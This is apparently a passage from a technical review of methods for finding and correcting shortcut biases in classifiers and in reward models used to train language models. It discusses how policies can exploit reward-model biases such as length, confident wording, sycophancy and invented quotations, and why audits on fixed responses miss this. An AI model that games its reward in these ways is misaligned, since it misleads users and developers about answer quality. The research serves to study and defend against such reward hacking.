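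Refitting only BERT's last layer with DFR brought no comparable gain on HANS. A model can also become less sensitive to a list of cues without getting better at the task. In the editing test, DFR reduced BERT's reliance on the confirmed patterns by 62%, but accuracy in the worst of the six MNLI groups fell from 62.1% to 37.9%.

DFR worked much better on CivilComments. Using UNMASK's groups, it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%, while BERT's average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% for DFR with human group labels. That figure comes from a separate experiment, so the small difference is only weak evidence that UNMASK's groups are better, but they were at least about as useful as the human ones.

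A simpler search achieves much of this. Ravuru and Srivastava also formed groups from the single words most strongly associated with a label, which requires no language model:

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy of BERT with DFR |
|---|---:|
| No groups (standard training) | 59.0% |
| Single words | 64.8% |
| Single words that pass UNMASK's filter | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o's proposals without the filter | 65.1% |
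| UNMASK | 71.8% |

The filtered word list provided about 70% of UNMASK's gain. The unfiltered word list outperformed UNMASK, 69.3% to 66.0%, when a product of experts replaced DFR. For each of the eight identities, UNMASK's version made fewer errors on harmless comments that mention the identity and more errors on toxic ones.

UNMASK finds patterns that a word list cannot express. The ten strongest single words were all insults, but six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained identity terms. Together, those six patterns covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, all except "male" and "female".

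### The limits of the search

UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can test. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses topic, style and anything else that depends on meaning. They also ran UNMASK's first stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. In the part of the benchmark about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. This could mean that this part has no superficial cues, or that it has cues the pattern language cannot express.

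The search is also likely to miss rare cues, because it starts from 5,000 examples and keeps ten patterns. A phrase such as "video games" may be strongly associated with a label but occur too rarely to be kept. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with an open-weight model instead of GPT-4o, eight of the final ten patterns were similar. The result is therefore fairly stable, but both searches used the same sample and could miss the same cues, so their agreement does not show how much is missing.

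The MNLI results are also a weak test of finding unknown biases. Researchers had described the effects of overlap and negation years before, and GPT-4o was very probably trained on their papers. Its instructions give word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a pattern may measure. The search's success does not conflict with the theorem of Lin and colleagues, because GPT-4o supplements the MNLI training data with outside knowledge about which features a task should depend on.

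That knowledge can be wrong, and the later stages do not correct it, because they test whether a classifier uses a cue, not whether it should. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them, along with any other known patterns, lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. UNMASK therefore treats insults as a shortcut, although they are a large part of what makes a comment toxic.

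On two sets of film reviews, by contrast, the filter selected sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible", but the editing test found that BERT exploited none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test works, because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a rewritten review still expressed it in other ways, and BERT's answer hardly changed. The result therefore shows that BERT does not depend on particular words, but not that the test distinguishes legitimate cues from misleading ones.

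The patterns in RewardBench2 need the same kind of judgement. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses them. In one part of the benchmark, responses of more than 300 words were rejected more often. In the mathematics part, the preferred responses were more likely to offer to help solve the problem "step by step", which is not evidence that the answer is correct. The strongest pattern, with an odds ratio of 161, was refusing a request for personal information. A reward model that learned to favour such refusals might be doing what its developers want, unless it also favoured them when the request was harmless.

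## Experiments on reward models for language models

A reward model scores responses so that developers can train a language model, called the policy, to write responses with high scores. Like an NLI classifier, a reward model can learn an unreliable cue from its training data, but correcting it is harder in one respect, because each correction also changes Q. Training shifts the policy towards responses that the corrected reward model scores highly, whereas correcting an NLI classifier does not change the sentences that users write, so Q stays the same.

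### How a reward model comes to favour long answers

Developers usually collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which one is better. They then fit a reward r so that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is the Bradley–Terry model. People choose the longer response somewhat more often. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite an estimate by Findeis and others for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. A language model that applied the rule "prefer the longer response" matched 57.1% of the users' choices.

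Suppose two answers differ only in length and people choose the longer one 57% of the time. The fitted reward for the longer answer is then higher by log(0.57/0.43) ≈ 0.28. That is a small difference, but training can amplify it. The usual training objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, known as the reference policy. The best policy under this objective is

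π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.28 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 17. If the reference policy writes long and short answers equally often, the trained policy writes long ones 94% of the time.

The reward model then has to judge responses unlike those developers checked it on. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence of this from Ryan Park and others, who studied DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The reward implied by the trained policy correlated only weakly with response length on preference data from the training distribution, but substantially on the policy's own responses.

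A longer answer can contain more useful information, so length is not purely a misleading cue. Bu and others found that two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

### Removing one feature from the reward

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "audit distribution" for the fixed distribution of responses on which developers evaluate a reward model. Let Φ = (φ₁, …, φ_K) measure features of a response, such as its length, its stated confidence and its sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user regardless of the truth. The linear reliance of the reward r on these features is

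g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ r],

with expectations over the audit distribution. These are the coefficients of the linear combination of features that best approximates the reward. The standard correction for feature i subtracts its term:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢ φᵢ(x, y).

After the correction, the reward's reliance on feature i is exactly zero on the audit distribution, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. The corrected reward therefore passes an audit for feature i by construction. The coefficients can differ on the policy's responses unless the reward is exactly linear in the features.

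Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing a policy trained on r with one trained on r′. They consider the change in the true reward, which represents what developers want, and the change in the average of each biased feature other than the target.

| True reward | No other biased feature changes | Another biased feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
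| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Whether a correction succeeds can also depend on the audit data used to estimate g. The same correction may succeed when fitted to human judgements of responses but fail when fitted to a language model's judgements.

A feature counts as biased here if it does not affect the expected true reward on the audit distribution, given the prompt and the other features. By this definition, length often isn't a biased feature, because it is partly informative. Lamparth and colleagues reply that anyone who corrects for a feature has already declared it biased.

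### What an audit on fixed responses cannot show

Their main theorem is that no score that depends only on the audit distribution can distinguish among success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true reward of every audited response. Such scores include accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench2, which UNMASK searched for superficial patterns.

The proof uses three features: the target φ₁, a second bias φ₂ and quality φ₃. The true reward is φ₃, and the reward model's score is φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃. The features are independent on the audit distribution, and the correction leaves φ₂ + φ₃. Four reference policies differ only in how the target correlates with the other two features. With normally distributed features, the correction changes the average of φ₂ by −ρ₁₂/β and the average of φ₃ by −ρ₁₃/β, where ρ is the correlation under the reference policy. The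 table shows the case β = 1.

| ρ₁₂ (target and second bias) | ρ₁₃ (target and quality) | Change in second bias | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audited responses are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too.

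In the third row the second bias becomes weaker, which counts as "substitution" because the definition includes changes in either direction. If ρ₁₂ were −0.5, the second bias would grow by 0.5, so the theorem also covers substitution in the ordinary sense. For example, if a policy's longer answers tend to sound less confident, a reward for length holds confidence down, and removing that reward lets confidence rise. Li, Evtimov and colleagues had observed a similar effect in image models, where correcting one bias increased reliance on others.

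The proof resembles the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, in which two processes produced identical data and the developer did not know which feature was core. In this proof, the developer may know the core feature and even the true reward, but does not know which responses the policy will write.

The theorem requires the audited responses to come from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can weight them by exp(r/β) and exp(r′/β) to estimate how both trained policies would behave. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

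Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the reward. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. Corrections generally change the scale, so they can alter the policy in a way that ranking tests cannot detect.

Audit scores are still useful. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Xueru Wen and others, who optimised policies against ten reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 when the reward model only selected among responses and 0.61 when it supplied the signal for reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores therefore predict policy performance imperfectly, and the theorem explains why refining the benchmark cannot fully solve this problem.

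A companion theorem shows that a developer can always identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and every biased feature on the responses of both policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the table defines each outcome by those measurements. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward with at least two reference policies and reporting at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Applying the theorem still requires a list of biased features and a good substitute for the true reward.

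### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points from each reward per 100 tokens of response, and trained four policies for each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

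They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. For TriviaQA, the policies also had to state the probability that each answer was correct.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
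| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

At λ = 8, the policy was more confident but less accurate, and the lower AUC means that its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

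Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They argue that language models tend to hedge and elaborate when unsure, while reward models favour confident wording, so a length penalty discourages the hedging but leaves the reward for confidence in place. They did not measure how strongly the reward depends on confidence in the trained policy's responses, which would have tested this directly. More confident wording also does not make an answer wrong, so it cannot by itself explain a 15-point fall in accuracy. Some of that fall may be due to overcorrection.

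The strength of the penalty matters too. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by 12 tokens, and a penalty of λ = 4 more than reversed this. At that setting, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy was 0.47 to 0.57, which includes the accuracy without a penalty. Clear harm appeared only at λ = 8, when responses were well below their original length. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that a moderate one does. It also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

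Sycophancy did not change significantly, although there was some reason to expect it to. Lamparth and colleagues separately analysed 14,375 responses in which eight language models advised Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A preference for shorter answers could therefore favour endorsement, but this correlation does not show that it would.

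### Two published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-evaluated two existing corrections for length on five reward models. The first, a calibration method by Huang and others, fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the prediction from the reward. The second, a probe by Fein and others, finds a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, then removes that direction. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the probe paper and the re-evaluation, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

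A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Across all AlpacaEval responses, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and there the correlation grew slightly:

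| Average over five reward models | Uncorrected | Calibration | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Size of correlation within AlpacaEval prompts | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Size of correlation within GSM8K prompts | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of selected GSM8K answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

On AlpacaEval, the calibration switched three of the five reward models from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers after calibration.

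The effects on quality were mixed and mostly small. In length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval, two calibrated reward models selected responses that lost to their uncorrected versions' selections more often than they won, while two others selected responses that won more often. The largest loss on GSM8K was 3.6 percentage points. The probe improved the AlpacaEval selections for four reward models and worsened them for one. Without measurements of the other biased features, it is impossible to tell whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection. These results come from selecting responses, which is a milder test than training a policy.

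### How published work checks its corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to establish success as they define it. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the re-evaluation above. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy's responses but did not report what happened to a stated list of other biased features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses.

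The published evidence therefore cannot show whether the 30 corrections removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. Most of them may still have helped, and the survey applies a standard that did not exist when they were published.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that even a study that met the standard could claim only "no substitution within the measured panel". A policy can still exploit a feature that nobody measures. They cite an automated audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy of the reward model used in their GRPO experiment. For 10 of 17 candidate features, the reward model rewarded the feature while a language model acting as judge penalised it. The ten included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from a named official. Few developers would think to monitor triple spaces, but an automated search like this can suggest features to add. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy caution that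 a policy does not necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

### Methods that promise more

Three other papers aim to correct reward models more generally. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which a method can recover the unbiased content of a response. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits a reward model's dependence on attributes from a fixed list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to discover what a reward model favours.

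| Method | Bias named in advance | Policy trained as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues, first theorem and experiments | Yes | No |
| Ng and colleagues, second theorem | No | No |
| BiasReducer | Yes, as a list of attributes | Yes |
| RewardExplainer | No | No |

### Guarantees from representation learning

Ng and colleagues assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response. In their first theorem, the developer supplies a surrogate S for the bias, such as response length. The hidden variables that depend on S are biased, and the largest set independent of S is bias-free. The theorem states that one can recover the bias-free set, up to an invertible transformation, if the text determines the hidden variables and any event that depends on the biased variables has different probabilities under at least two values of S.

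A reward model trained on the recovered variables cannot use the bias, but it also loses anything valuable that correlates with S. For example, if longer answers tend to be more informative, informativeness depends on length, so the bias-free set excludes it.

The second theorem uses several human labellers instead of a surrogate. Each labeller's reward must be a linear function of some of the hidden variables, plus noise, and the labellers' weights must vary enough to span all the variables. The method then recovers the variables that all labellers share. These are the bias-free variables if every labeller uses all the bias-free variables and no biased variable influences every labeller.

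Different labellers thus play the same role as different environments in invariant risk minimisation. Neither method can distinguish a bias from a core feature if every labeller or environment shares that bias. Length could easily be such a bias, since labellers in many datasets tend to prefer longer answers.

The experiments on text cover only the first theorem. In one, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to some responses so that agreement with the user predicted the preferred answer in training, then varied this relation in the test data. The worst accuracy across the test sets was 63% for their method, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for an existing correction. In another, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the worst accuracies were 60%, 31% and 34% respectively. Their method clearly outperformed the other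 two on these planted biases, but guessing would give about 50%.

### Edits to a list of attributes

BiasReducer changes only the last layer of a reward model, which computes the score as wᵀh + b from an internal representation h. It works with predefined attributes that include length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use:

1. Train an encoder on the differences between preferred and rejected responses, so that one coordinate tracks each attribute. Measured differences, such as word counts, and controlled rewrites show the encoder what each coordinate should represent.
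2. For each attribute, find the direction in h that varies with its coordinate, and reduce the component of w along that direction. Choose the size of the edit so that accuracy on held-out preferences falls by no more than a set amount.
3. For a new dataset, rank the attributes by how strongly they relate to the reward and by how much their edits change it. Apply the highest-ranked edit or a combination of several.

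The third step requires responses and their scores but no human preferences. It selects attributes that influence the reward but does not show that their influence is harmful. The people who wrote the list make that judgement.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs of responses in which superficial attributes can mislead. Combining several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. The gain on Arena-StyleConflict was the largest, but it only raised accuracy to about the level of random guessing.

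They also used GRPO to train two policies with the original and the edited version of one reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' responses:

| Policy and reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
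| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward produced shorter, less sycophantic responses without lowering their rated quality. The test comes close to the check that Lamparth and colleagues recommend, because it measures several properties of the policy's own responses. But the ratings did not include stated confidence, so the responses may still show the kind of overconfidence that followed the length penalty. Mistral-7B, the reward model in this test, had also improved more than average on all three benchmarks after the edits, so results may be less favourable for other reward models.

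### Discovery through counterfactual explanations

RewardExplainer doesn't need a list of attributes. It trains a language model, the explainer, to describe behaviours that make a reward model prefer one response to another. A second language model tests each proposed behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The explainer then learns to prefer explanations that pass over those that fail.

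For one reward model, training the explainer with this feedback raised the share of its explanations that passed the test in both directions from 32.3% to 48.4%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o. Just over half of the trained explainer's proposals still failed in at least one direction.

From 50 pairs of responses, He and colleagues identified six suspicious patterns in what Mistral-7B rewards: padding, polished language, repetition of the user's details, unrequested use cases, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Nobody had specified these patterns in advance, but the explainer's training data included two collections of known reward-model failures, and GPT-5.5 helped filter out patterns that reflect real quality. Like UNMASK, the method relies on another model's knowledge of the task instead of a person's.

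To correct a reward model, He et al. rewrite rejected responses to include the suspicious patterns, then train the reward model to keep preferring the better response. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses that exploit reward models. The control received an equal amount of ordinary preference data instead.

| Reward model | Original | Control | Corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
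| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data produced 60% to 71% of each gain. The targeted data added about 3 points for the first two reward models and less than half a point for the third. On JudgeBench, which measures general ability to judge responses, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for the first model and fell by 1.3 points for the second and 0.4 points for the third.

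These benchmarks use fixed responses, so they don't test how a policy trained against the corrected rewards would behave. For example, the correction targets precise statements of uncertainty. A false error margin can make an answer seem more credible, but an honest one is useful, and a reward model that penalizes both could teach a policy to omit uncertainty. The correction also targets assertive wording, which might offset this effect. Measuring which effect is stronger would require training a policy and examining its responses.
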